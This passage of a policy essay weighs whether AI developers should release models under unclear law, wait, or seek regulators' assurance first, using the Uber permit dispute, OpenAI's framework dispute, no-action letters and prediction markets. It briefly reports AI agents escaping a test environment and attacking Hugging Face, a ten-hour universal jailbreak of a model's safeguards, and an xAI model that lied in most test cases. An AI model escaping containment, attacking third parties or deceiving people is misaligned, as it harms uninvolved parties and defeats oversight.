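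The study seems to support letting another firm go first, although pioneers still benefited. Small firms seem to have chosen to wait, because the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. Stern answered "absolutely" when asked, on a video site run by the US research-training programme IGERT, whether the first product gains an economic advantage. The slow approval used up only 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

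The comparison with AI is also limited because no device maker could sell before approval. Stern's figures therefore measure the cost of being first to seek approval, not how a firm fares if it sells on its own reading of the rules. And because the FDA learned from its first applicants, the advantage of going second disappears if every firm waits.

### What firms do when they could wait

Many firms don't wait for clear rules. The EU's emissions trading scheme requires power companies to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. In *Regulatory Uncertainty*, a case study covering 80 percent of the German power generation industry, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) found that uncertainty about the scheme's future rules did not necessarily lead companies to postpone investments.

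They found that companies went ahead to secure resources that would give them a competitive edge, to make more of assets they already had, and to relieve pressure from society to act. *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary from the journal's publisher, adds that firms often invested sooner if they expected to gain by moving before competitors.

Older American evidence points the other way. Schwark cites a study of more than 20 US industry groups between 1947 and 1991, which found that firms invested less when antitrust enforcement was high. The study used enforcement as its measure of regulatory uncertainty, which is a rough measure because heavy enforcement may also discourage investment by firms that know exactly what the rules are.

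Neither study shows whether a developer should wait. Hoffmann and colleagues explain why managers went ahead, but not whether they did better than if they had waited. A power company that guessed wrong about carbon rules would typically own a less profitable plant, while an AI developer that guesses wrong may lose the product altogether.

### Who should settle the question

The German motives also support the case for waiting. Two of the three are private advantages, and a developer with a finished model has a similar interest in reading an unclear rule permissively. It also chooses and pays the lawyers who interpret the rule. Its interpretation can be sincere and still favour release, as a landlord and a tenant can each sincerely believe that the lease supports them.

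Competition makes it more likely that someone will release a forbidden product, because the firm with the most permissive reading of a vague rule releases first. Suppose a rule does forbid a product, and ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of concluding that it doesn't. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A developer that waits for the rule to be clarified can't stop the others from releasing, but it can avoid making the mistake itself.

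Regulators have interests too, which weakens this argument. An agency can stretch its powers, as Commerce arguably did in June, and a firm that waits for the agency's view defers to a party to the dispute. Courts are more neutral, but they usually rule only after somebody has acted. Commerce dropped its controls before any court had decided whether using a hosted model is an export. If every firm holds back, the question may never reach a judge. A developer's conflict of interest is therefore a good reason for it to distrust its own reading of the rules, but a weaker reason to accept the agency's.

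### Customers and regulators after a release

Withdrawing a product harms customers more than never offering it, once they have built on it and dropped their alternatives. Anthropic's customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when it was withdrawn. A hospital or software firm that had reorganised its work around a model for a year would lose far more. The developer counts its refunds and lost goodwill, but not what its customers spend on starting again.

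Chappidi and Singh examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a database of incidents. Organisations had dropped 85 percent of them after deployment, and legal concerns played a part in roughly two in five of the 91. When the same researchers surveyed practitioners, whose projects had mostly ended before deployment, legal concerns came up in only 1 of 17 cases. This may mean that firms give the law too little thought until a product is in use. The difference may also reflect the samples, since an incident database mostly records systems that reached the public and went wrong, and 17 cases are very few.

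Customers usually lose less from a delayed release than from a withdrawal, because people who never had a product have not reorganised anything around it. A developer can soften a withdrawal with notice periods and a substitute model.

Wide use also puts pressure on the regulator to accept the product. In the hosted example, suppose that a large user base halves the chance of a ban, to 0.15. Releasing is then worth 60 + 85 − 30 = 115 million, against 56 million for waiting. The firm's advantage from going first rises from 14 million to 59 million, only because the product has become harder to ban. A regulator that decides before release can judge the product on its merits, without having to consider the effect of a ban on existing users.

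A model's users can put pressure on regulators, but they also provide evidence about its safety. If millions of people rely on a model and few come to harm, a regulator should count that in its favour. Popularity doesn't guarantee protection, though, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

### If less careful rivals go ahead

When one firm waits, others still release products. *Stuck in translation* (Landers, Vayena and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of 46 people in Swiss digital health, including drug companies, start-ups, insurers and regulators, gathered between December 2020 and April 2021. Participants thought drug companies had stricter internal checks than start-ups. Some argued that unclear rules made drug companies hold back, which left more of the field to smaller firms and made products less responsible overall. Participants also suggested that many innovators launch without first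 contacting a regulator. The head of one start-up said that others had advised avoiding "regulatory-heavy pathways" as far as possible.

These are opinions, and Landers and colleagues did not count launches or injuries. But the mechanism is plausible, and it weakens any claim that one firm protects the public by waiting. Waiting protects people only if the firm's absence changes what they end up using.

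Even so, rivals' conduct gives a careful firm a public-spirited reason to release its product only if that product would draw customers away from worse ones. If it would mostly add new users, total risk goes up. The answer also depends on what is already available, since publishing a model's weights may add a lot of danger if the model is the first of its kind but adds little if anybody can already download one as capable.

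### Legal doubt is a poor measure of danger

Legal uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a model is safe. A hosted translation tool may be harmless even if its developer is unsure whether foreign customers' access counts as an export. Meanwhile, the White House framework excludes open-weight models, so a developer could publish weights that help hackers without any doubt about what the framework requires.

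Stern's defibrillators are a real example of the mismatch between legal uncertainty and risk. The modified devices were delayed because the FDA had filed them under a new code, and the delay was no indication of their risk to patients. But legal doubt can sometimes be a sign of risk. Legislators tend to write broad duties for products they fear, so a developer in a grey area has some reason to examine safety more closely, but it still has to assess the risk itself.

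A developer that delays a release should say whether its reason is legal uncertainty or safety, and what would end the delay. If it waits only for legal clearance, it may release a dangerous model once that clearance comes. If it treats every legal question as a safety warning, it may keep a useful and harmless product from people for years.

Delay protects people when somebody uses the time to learn about the product. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compared medical-device rules in the United States and the EU, and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American testing requirements. In its economic model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that would produce the greatest total benefit, and the EU could gain from more testing. An AI developer that only waits for a regulator to interpret a statute learns nothing new about its model.

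Testing before release has limits too. Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that when American regulators loosened their medical device rules, innovation increased and severe adverse events did not. These events became rarer for mature technologies and where firms faced greater liability, which Rogers thinks is consistent with standards and lawsuits substituting for advance review. Frontier models are not a mature technology, and courts have had little time to decide who is liable when one causes harm. The finding is more useful for a developer whose model closely resembles others that people have used safely for some time.

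## The case for releasing on a good-faith reading of the law

The argument for releasing starts from the principle that people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and that a government must tell people what is forbidden before it punishes them for doing it. On this view, waiting until the rules are clear wrongly treats an unclear rule as a ban, and a developer that has read the law carefully and sincerely concluded that its release is legal doesn't need an official to agree first.

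### Fair notice

American courts call this principle fair notice and base it on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. General Electric won a case on it in 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency had fined the company $25,000 for distilling a contaminated solvent to reuse part of it instead of incinerating the whole batch. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the agency's interpretation of its own rules but threw out the fine because a careful reader could not have found that interpretation in the text.

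General Electric kept its money but had to follow the agency's interpretation from then on. Fair notice therefore protects a developer from only part of F, the cost of releasing a product that later guidance forbids. If half of the 200 million in the first section's example is a fine that a court would cancel, the expected penalty falls from 60 million to 30 million, and the firm's net gain from releasing rises from 14 million to 44 million. The other half, the cost of withdrawing the product, remains. Fair notice would have done little for Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department did not fine it for launching Fable 5 but only forbade it to continue.

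The principle is also weaker for businesses than for individuals. In a 1982 case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said that economic rules may be vaguer than others, partly because a business can study the law in advance and may be able to ask the agency what it means. A developer that asked and got no reply therefore has a stronger argument that it lacked fair notice than one that never asked.

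### What users lose and what regulators learn

Delay also affects people who would have used the product. If nobody improves it in the meantime, a six-month delay removes six months of its benefits as well as its harms. In the example, early release did 30 million of harm to other people. If users also got 8 million a month of value beyond what they paid, they would gain 48 million over the six months, and the more pessimistic of the two public totals would rise from −16 million to +32 million.

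A coding model released in February 2026 could help both defenders and attackers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), US government testers with early access used the model to find unknown software bugs, which they planned to report so that the makers could fix them. Each week without such a tool leaves defenders with more bugs they don't know about. But British government testers needed only about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak against the model's safeguards, so attackers could benefit too. A developer that cites lost benefits as a reason to release has to estimate honestly how much each group would gain.

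Regulators also need evidence that may only come from AI systems in operation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. California responded with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It lets the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks, but they must publish and follow them. It also gives the state information that legislators can use in later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

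People can be harmed before legislators learn of a gap in the law. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, SB 53, called the gap a mistake. By late August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The attack revealed a gap that legislators had missed, but it damaged Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part. It also came from testing, so delaying the models' public release would not have prevented it.

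### Growing first and changing the law afterwards

Some firms release in a legal grey area because they expect to change the law. Pollman and Barry (2017) named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. They apply the term to firms for which changing the law is a large part of the business plan, such as Airbnb, Tesla and the ride-hailing company Uber. The firm enters the market quickly and tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If they do respond, it asks its users for political support. Uber's app, for example, could show petitions to the people who used it to book rides.

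Pollman and Barry think the strategy suits well-funded, well-connected start-ups that can expand fast and have mass appeal. They think it works best against state and local laws, and when the firm fights in politics instead of in court. A city council that bans a popular service can face complaints from thousands of voters who use it.

AI developers have the money, connections and users to release a model under unclear rules, but they are less well placed when the rules are US export controls, which are federal law and carry criminal penalties. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after launch, before many customers had come to depend on it. Releasing under unclear rules should work better for a consumer chatbot facing a state rule.

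A firm that relies on a good-faith reading of the law needs that reading to be correct, whereas a firm that plans to grow too big to ban can succeed with enough users, even if it was breaking the law all along. The public may benefit, because some of the laws that such firms attack are outdated and protect incumbents. But Pollman and Barry warn that these companies will generally use their political power for their own interests, and that the harm to society can be significant.

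### Too much caution or too little

Defenders of release often argue that unclear rules make firms too cautious, but *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) concludes that uncertainty can push firms in either direction. When a firm is unsure where a court will draw the line, taking extra care lowers its chance of being found in violation, which encourages it to do more than the law requires. The firm may also escape punishment after taking too little care, however, which encourages it to do less.

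Suppose each week of safety testing costs a developer 2 million, and the penalty for testing for less time than the law turns out to require is 30 million. If the law clearly requires six weeks, the developer tests for six weeks and pays 12 million. An unclear rule could have the same average requirement with a narrow or a wide range. Under the narrow rule, the requirement is equally likely to be five, six or seven weeks. Under the wide one, it is equally likely to be twelve weeks, six weeks or, if the law doesn't cover the product, zero.

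| Weeks of testing | Expected cost, narrow doubt (millions) | Expected cost, wide doubt (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 6 | 22 | 22 |
| 7 | 14 | 24 |
| 12 | 24 | 24 |

Under narrow doubt, where a developer knows it must test but not exactly how much, its cheapest choice is seven weeks of testing, one more than the average requirement. Such a developer will tend to test more than the law requires. Under wide doubt, where the developer is unsure whether the law applies, its cheapest choice is no testing at all, which gives it a reason to risk releasing without any.

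Once the penalty passes 36 million, the cheapest choice under wide doubt jumps from no testing to twelve weeks of testing. Fair notice has the opposite effect, because a court that cancels fines when a rule is very unclear lowers the expected penalty in the cases where firms already have the most reason to gamble. The example leaves out lawsuits by injured people and damage to the firm's reputation, both of which would favour testing.

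Vague law does not always benefit firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarises a model in which more uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger violations. A developer facing such a regulator should want clearer rules, even strict ones.

### Uber's self-driving cars

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee at the wheel. California required a permit to test such cars, and 20 companies had one, but Uber did not. Uber argued that the state's definition covered only technology able to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. Because its cars needed constant monitoring, Uber claimed they were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot, which needed no permit.

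The reading had some support in the text, but California's testing rules at the time required a trained driver in the seat, ready to take over. If having a watchful human on board took a car outside the definition, the permit system would have covered none of the tests the state designed it for.

A permit cost $150, so cost doesn't explain Uber's refusal to get one. Uber said it objected on principle. A permit would also have required Uber to report crashes and each time a human had to take over, which it avoided as long as its reading of the law held.

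On the day of the launch, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop. The guidance was no longer ambiguous, since the responsible authority had said that the rule applied. Uber could have challenged the order in court, but it kept driving for a week, until the department revoked the registrations of its 16 test cars. The next day Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. The test cars had hardly any customers Uber could mobilise, unlike its ride-hailing business, which had millions.

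Uber got a California permit in March 2017, so it lost about three months of testing there by misreading the law. On 18 March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The board blamed the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

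The permit dispute did not cause Herzberg's death. Arizona required no permit, and by then Uber held one in California. Uber's legal position was clearer in Tempe than it had ever been in San Francisco, but its cars were still dangerous. The dispute did give some warning, however, because a company that leaves a state to avoid its safety reporting is likely to choose one with less oversight.

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

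On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level. SB 53 legally requires OpenAI to follow that framework.

The dispute concerns a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes how models able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation without human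 direction. OpenAI said it had meant that phrase to limit the safeguard requirement too, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

The critics' reading is more natural, because a reader would expect to find the requirements in the column that lists them. A second table gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it mentions a misalignment report under long-range autonomy. If High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards, that entry would add little for cyber models, although it would still matter for models with other dangerous skills.

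OpenAI's factual claim is weaker than its textual one. OpenAI admits in its system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reports there that US government testers saw the model making new findings after tens of hours of work. That falls short of running a cyberattack unaided, but it gives little reason for confidence in OpenAI's claim. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, though not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not meet the standard if the safeguards applied. Compliance therefore depended almost entirely on its reading of the text.

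Fair notice does not support the release here, because OpenAI wrote the rule itself. The company knew the wording was ambiguous before it published the system card, which says it had "recently realized" this. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the text before the release. Doing so would have caused some embarrassment and perhaps a few days' delay.

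The dispute remains publicly unresolved. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May OpenAI published a separate framework to meet legal requirements, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model since. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

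No public enforcement action appears to have followed the GPT-5.3-Codex release. California did sue OpenAI in November, but the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face attack and other testing incidents, and relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, so it is clearly willing to hold a developer to its promises. A violation in the GPT-5.3-Codex release could cost OpenAI at most $1 million. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even $10 million would barely affect a release decision at a company of OpenAI's size.

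### Telling a good-faith reading from a convenient one

Both companies probably believed their readings, so sincerity can't be the whole test. SB 53 excuses a false statement about safety only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception doesn't extend to a failure to follow the framework, but its two-part test makes sense for any reading of an unclear rule.

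A written analysis helps only if the developer finishes it before the release, when it could still change the decision. It should include the best argument against the developer's view and the facts that would prove that view wrong. Uber's analysis would have had to explain which cars the permit rule did cover. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in August 2025 the developer xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In an analysis written before the result came in, xAI would have had to state that exemption.

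Outside advice matters because staff are under pressure even in careful companies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that an earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI's internal safety group confirmed the judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but there is no public record of an outside opinion on the framework's wording before the launch. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve a dispute over such wording before a model ships. A developer can partly fill the gap by paying an outside lawyer to argue the other side and keeping a record of the answer, whether or not it is welcome.

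Being able to withdraw a release limits the harm if the developer has misread the law. Uber moved its cars out of San Francisco a day after losing their registrations, and OpenAI could have switched off GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, so it needs a much stronger legal reading to justify releasing under unclear rules.

Telling the regulator is the hardest of these steps for a firm whose reading of the law is convenient, because the regulator may object early. OpenAI disclosed its reading on the day of release, in a note deep inside a technical document. It could have raised the question earlier, because large developers in California already send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Uber was open about its position from the first day but ignored the regulator's reply. A developer that discloses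 its reading doesn't have to wait for permission, but if the regulator answers that the rule applies, the developer should stop or go to court.

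## The case for asking the regulator first

A developer can also ask the regulator before the release, when an unfavorable answer would affect only its plans. The best-documented way to do this is the American no-action letter.

### How a no-action letter works

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that polices consumer lending, gives the clearest account of the process in its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025). Under that policy, a request went through these steps.

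1. The firm describes its product, names the law it is unsure about, and explains what need the product meets that nothing else on the market does. Giving misleading or incomplete information may be a crime.
2. The bureau posts the application online, without the confidential parts, and takes public comments for 60 days. It also invites the firm's competitors to apply, because it won't give a letter on any topic to one firm alone.
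3. Staff check the firm's claims and consider the bureau's enforcement priorities, its resources and the risk of a lawsuit. The bureau has complete discretion to refuse.
4. If the bureau agrees, its director signs a letter and the bureau publishes it. For two years the bureau will not bring a case against the named firm over the described product under the laws listed. It does not endorse the product or rule on what the law means.
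5. The firm reports any material change, and any sign that the product is not performing as it predicted.
6. The letter ends after two years, or earlier if the firm breaks the conditions or the law changes. It ends automatically if the firm materially changes the product without getting an amendment. The bureau will not normally punish the firm afterwards for what it did under the letter.

A letter like this binds at most the agency that issued it, so state officials and private plaintiffs can still sue over the same product. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, a no-action letter binds only the division that wrote it, not the commissioners. The consumer bureau's first letter, from 2017, did not bind even the bureau, which could revoke it at any time for any reason, according to Mondaq.

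The bureau published the policy in January 2025 and withdrew it in May, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

### What a quick answer is worth

Asking first can be better for the developer than either releasing or waiting. In the earlier example of a hosted model that would later earn 100 million if lawful, releasing at once was worth 70 million and waiting six months was worth 56 million. Suppose the regulator answers after two months, and the developer's losses to rivals are proportional to the delay. If the answer is yes, the developer earns 40 million in the remaining four months and 100 million later, minus about 7 million lost to rivals. With a 70 percent chance of a yes, asking is worth about 93 million.

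Asking first also benefits the public. The developer then sells the product for only four of the six months, and only if it is lawful, so the expected harm from early release falls from 30 million to 14 million. But if the regulator takes more than four and a half months to answer, the developer does better to release without asking.

Asking also teaches the regulator about the product. As a condition of the 2017 letter, the lender that received it had to report regularly on its lending so that the CFPB could learn how new kinds of credit model affect real decisions.

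Competitors can also learn the agency's position from a published letter, which OpenAI's rivals could not do after the go-ahead for GPT-5.6. But only the firm that asks has to do the work of getting the answer, so each firm has a reason to let another one ask.

### Upstart and the model that kept changing

The bureau gave that 2017 letter to Upstart, whose model banks use to decide who gets a loan and at what price. The model uses machine learning and unusual data, such as an applicant's education. US law forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex, among other things, and a model can disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input.

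Upstart had a good reason to ask the CFPB. According to Banking Exchange's *CFPB grants first no-action letter*, the company wrote that the legal principles were clear enough, but that its model and applicants would change over time, so nobody could be sure what facts the principles would apply to. It added that some certainty would help it raise money.

The bureau renewed the letter in November 2020 for three years. Upstart's shares began trading the next month, giving the company an initial market value of $1.88 billion. In 2025, to justify stricter conditions, the bureau complained that outsiders had taken the letter as an endorsement and that Upstart had become the market leader although other companies had similar models. This sequence of events does not prove that the letter caused Upstart's success.

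On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add a significant number of variables to its model. The bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart responded by asking for the letter to expire early, on 30 May. The bureau treated this as a request to end the letter, and ended it in June. According to the order, as reported by Banking Dive, Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" that proper review would not allow.

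Upstart gave up its protection to avoid a review of unknown length. This suggests that, at least by 2022, the company considered delay a bigger problem than the risk of a bureau case.

The letter also never settled the question Upstart had raised. Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) reported that the bureau, when it ended the letter, denied endorsing the model and said it had not done the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law. By then Upstart had operated under the two letters for nearly five years, and its bank partners had made 1.3 million loans in 2021 alone.

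After non-profit groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, which found "statistically and practically significant" gaps in approval rates for Black applicants. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to assess whether the model was lawful, and the monitor ended the arrangement. A gap in approval rates doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination. But the regulator's comfort letter reduced the doubt for Upstart and not for borrowers, so such a letter protects the public only if the regulator does the analysis before signing.

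Frontier developers change their products more often than Upstart did. A letter describing OpenAI's February model in detail would have been out of date by June.

A developer can partly avoid the problem by asking a question that has the same answer for most versions of a model. One such question is whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export, and a letter answering it could stay valid through many updates. The developer would need a new answer on whether a model is safe enough each time its abilities change, but a letter on safety could set limits on what the model may do in agreed tests and allow any update that stays within them. This works only if the tests are good, and in February OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

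### PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now* explains that US law treats many of these contracts as derivatives, and that firms may offer them only on exchanges the CFTC has approved. Three markets approached this rule differently.

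Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked the CFTC for an exception to run PredictIt, a small non-profit market on politics for academic research. In October 2014 the CFTC's market oversight staff wrote that they would not recommend enforcement if the university kept to its plan, which capped investments at $850 per trader and each contract at 5,000 traders. The University of Iowa had run a market under a similar letter since 1992, according to Steptoe (2023).

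In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. They accused the university of breaking the letter's terms, did not say which ones, and ordered PredictIt to close its remaining contracts by 15 February 2023. Market operators, traders and academics sued, but the university did not.

In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that courts could review the CFTC's withdrawal of the letter, rejecting the agency's argument that the withdrawal was like a prosecutor's decision whether to bring a case. The court held that the letter was a licence, since the university had asked for permission before spending heavily on the market. Under the CFTC's regulations, a recipient "may rely" on such a letter, so withdrawing it also had legal consequences. The court found the withdrawal probably unlawful because the staff had not explained it, and ordered that PredictIt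 could stay open while the case continued.

The ruling made new law. One of the three judges dissented, and Courthouse News reported that another, who agreed with the result, knew of no other federal appeals court that had gone so far. The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but Brookings expected that it could affect other agencies that issue no-action letters, including the SEC. Firms with letters would be safer, but an agency that finds a letter hard to withdraw has a reason to issue fewer.

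PredictIt settled with the CFTC in July 2025. By its own account (PredictIt, 2025), a court declared the CFTC's attempts to close the market invalid and barred it from trying again based on the market's current structure. The letter had protected the market, but it took nearly three years of litigation.

Polymarket opened in about June 2020 without asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) or registering with it. By January 2022 it had offered more than 900 markets. That month the CFTC (2022) ordered it to wind down those that broke the law and fined it $1.4 million, an amount reduced because Polymarket cooperated. In November 2025, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, the CFTC amended an order that lets a company trading as Polymarket US run an approved exchange.

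Kalshi sought approval as an exchange but still ran into legal trouble. Soon after the PredictIt ruling, the CFTC refused to let it list contracts on control of Congress, and Kalshi had to sue before it could offer them. Its federal approval has not protected it from the states either. On 28 August 2026, another federal appeals court refused to stop Nevada from applying its gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts, CBS News reported in *Court hands U.S. states a win*. Appeals courts disagree on the question, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face Appeals Court Split* (2026).

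The CFTC has sided with prediction markets, and by June it had sued nine states to keep them from regulating those markets. But even a regulator that goes to court for the firms it approves can't guarantee that other authorities won't act against them. An AI developer with a federal assurance would face the same difficulty if a state attorney general disagreed.

In October 2025 Kalshi handled $4.4 billion of trades and Polymarket about $3 billion, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Spares Polymarket, Gemini, Aristotle and MIAXdx From Swap Reporting Rules*. Kalshi, which asked the regulator first, was ahead, but Polymarket had mostly caught up despite its fine. PredictIt stayed small because its letter required it to. Its operator, Aristotle, applied for a full licence in late 2021 but did not get one until September 2025, during what Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval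 to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025) called a spate of approvals.

These outcomes don't prove that asking is a mistake. Polymarket went almost four years without an approved US exchange, and a firm that ignored the rules in 2020 could not have counted on the CFTC becoming much friendlier to the whole industry in 2025. But a $1.4 million fine was too small to deter a company that expected to grow very large, and Aristotle's long wait gave other firms little reason to ask first.

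### Why firms seldom ask

American taxpayers have long been able to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how it would tax a deal before they make it. The IRS answers with a private letter ruling, which the taxpayer can rely on. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) found that few taxpayers use this option. In 2007 the IRS issued 1,436 rulings, while taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 internal appeals. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because some of those disputes were about facts that no ruling could have settled.

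The fee only partly explains why taxpayers asked for few rulings. It was $10,000 in 2007, but they had asked for few even when rulings were free. A ruling rarely took less than 90 days, and one on a novel question could take up to a year, although officials often told the taxpayer within 21 days which way they were leaning.

Givati's main explanation is that asking weakens the taxpayer's position.

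- It guarantees attention. The IRS audited about 1 percent of individual returns, but it examines every request for a ruling.
- It points to the weak spot. The IRS audited nearly all the largest companies in some industries, but its auditors could still miss a doubtful item that a request would have shown them.
- It brings in better-informed officials. Specialists in the national office write the rulings, while local staff do the audits and are more likely to make a mistake in the taxpayer's favour.
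- It makes a favourable answer more expensive for the agency. The IRS publishes its rulings, and other taxpayers will expect the same treatment.
- It gives up a bargaining position that the taxpayer would have had after completing the deal.

Givati illustrates the last point with a deal worth $100,000 before tax. A court would set the tax at $80,000 with a probability of 0.8 and at $20,000 otherwise, so the expected tax is $68,000 and the expected profit is $32,000. The taxpayer could make $40,000 from a different deal. If the taxpayer asks the IRS first and it demands $80,000, the taxpayer takes the other deal and the IRS never has to defend its view. If the taxpayer has already completed the deal, accepting the demand leaves $20,000, so the taxpayer does better on average by going to court. The IRS may then settle for the lower tax if it fears losing in court and setting a precedent.

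An AI developer has similar reasons not to ask. It can't hide the launch of a frontier model, but it can hope that nobody will question a particular sentence in its safety framework. A regulator that knows every rival will read its answer may also refuse something it would have tolerated if nobody had asked. A refusal is worse for the developer than no answer, because a developer that goes ahead after a written refusal can hardly claim that it lacked fair notice or acted on a good-faith reading of the rules.

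In the example, these effects would have to be large to change the decision. Asking the regulator and waiting two months for an answer is still better than releasing the hosted model without asking, unless asking raises the chance of a refusal from 30 percent to more than about 47 percent. For the open-weight model, whose early release was worth only 40 million, the chance of a refusal would have to exceed 70 percent.

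Givati notes that taxpayers likewise ask the IRS about certain transactions in which a mistake has severe consequences, such as splitting off part of a company without triggering tax. In 2007, the IRS issued 123 rulings on such splits and on dealings by private foundations. Publishing a model's weights is the nearest equivalent for an AI developer, and the best reason to ask first.

The taxpayers in Givati's paper also risked little by not asking the IRS, which could rarely penalise a reasonable reading of an unclear law. A developer that could face criminal penalties under export law has much more to gain from an answer.

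### What AI developers can use now

EU sandboxes offer the strongest legal protection because they include relief from fines under the AI Act. They may suit a start-up with a medical or hiring tool better than a frontier developer. National authorities run most of them, but the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It is therefore unclear how much a national sandbox would help the maker of such a model.

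The AI Office also advises developers and helps write codes of practice, according to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues. Until formal standards exist, a developer can rely on an approved code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the code does not give it immunity. Informal advice offers even less protection, and a developer that asks for it reveals its doubts to the office that could later investigate it.

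Some American states offer relief from their own laws. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets a firm test an AI system in a sandbox for up to 36 months, and the attorney general may not prosecute the firm for breaking a rule the state has waived. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation. Neither state can waive federal law, so neither could have helped Anthropic in June.

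Testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, give developers contact with the unit but do not settle whether a release is legal, as the ban on Fable 5 showed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the unit was called the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its testers can find dangerous flaws that the developer has missed, which is still a good reason to take part.

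| Route | What the developer gets | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | Supervised testing under an agreed plan | Yes, from fines under the AI Act, but not from claims for damage |
| EU AI Office | Advice and codes of practice | None from advice; following a code helps to show compliance |
| Texas and Utah schemes | Testing with some state rules waived or relaxed | Yes, but only under that state's law |
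| CAISI agreement | Expert testing before and after release | None |
| White House framework | Up to 30 days of official review | None known, since the text is unpublished |

A developer could ask the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, for an advisory opinion on whether foreign customers' use of a hosted model needs a licence. Such an opinion is the closest thing to a comfort letter on the export question. The three opinions BIS had already published did not protect Anthropic. One addressed to Anthropic might not have stopped Lutnick's letter either, but it would have given the company a stronger case in court and made any penalty for the three days before the ban very hard to defend.

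## How regulators treated firms that moved first: digital tokens

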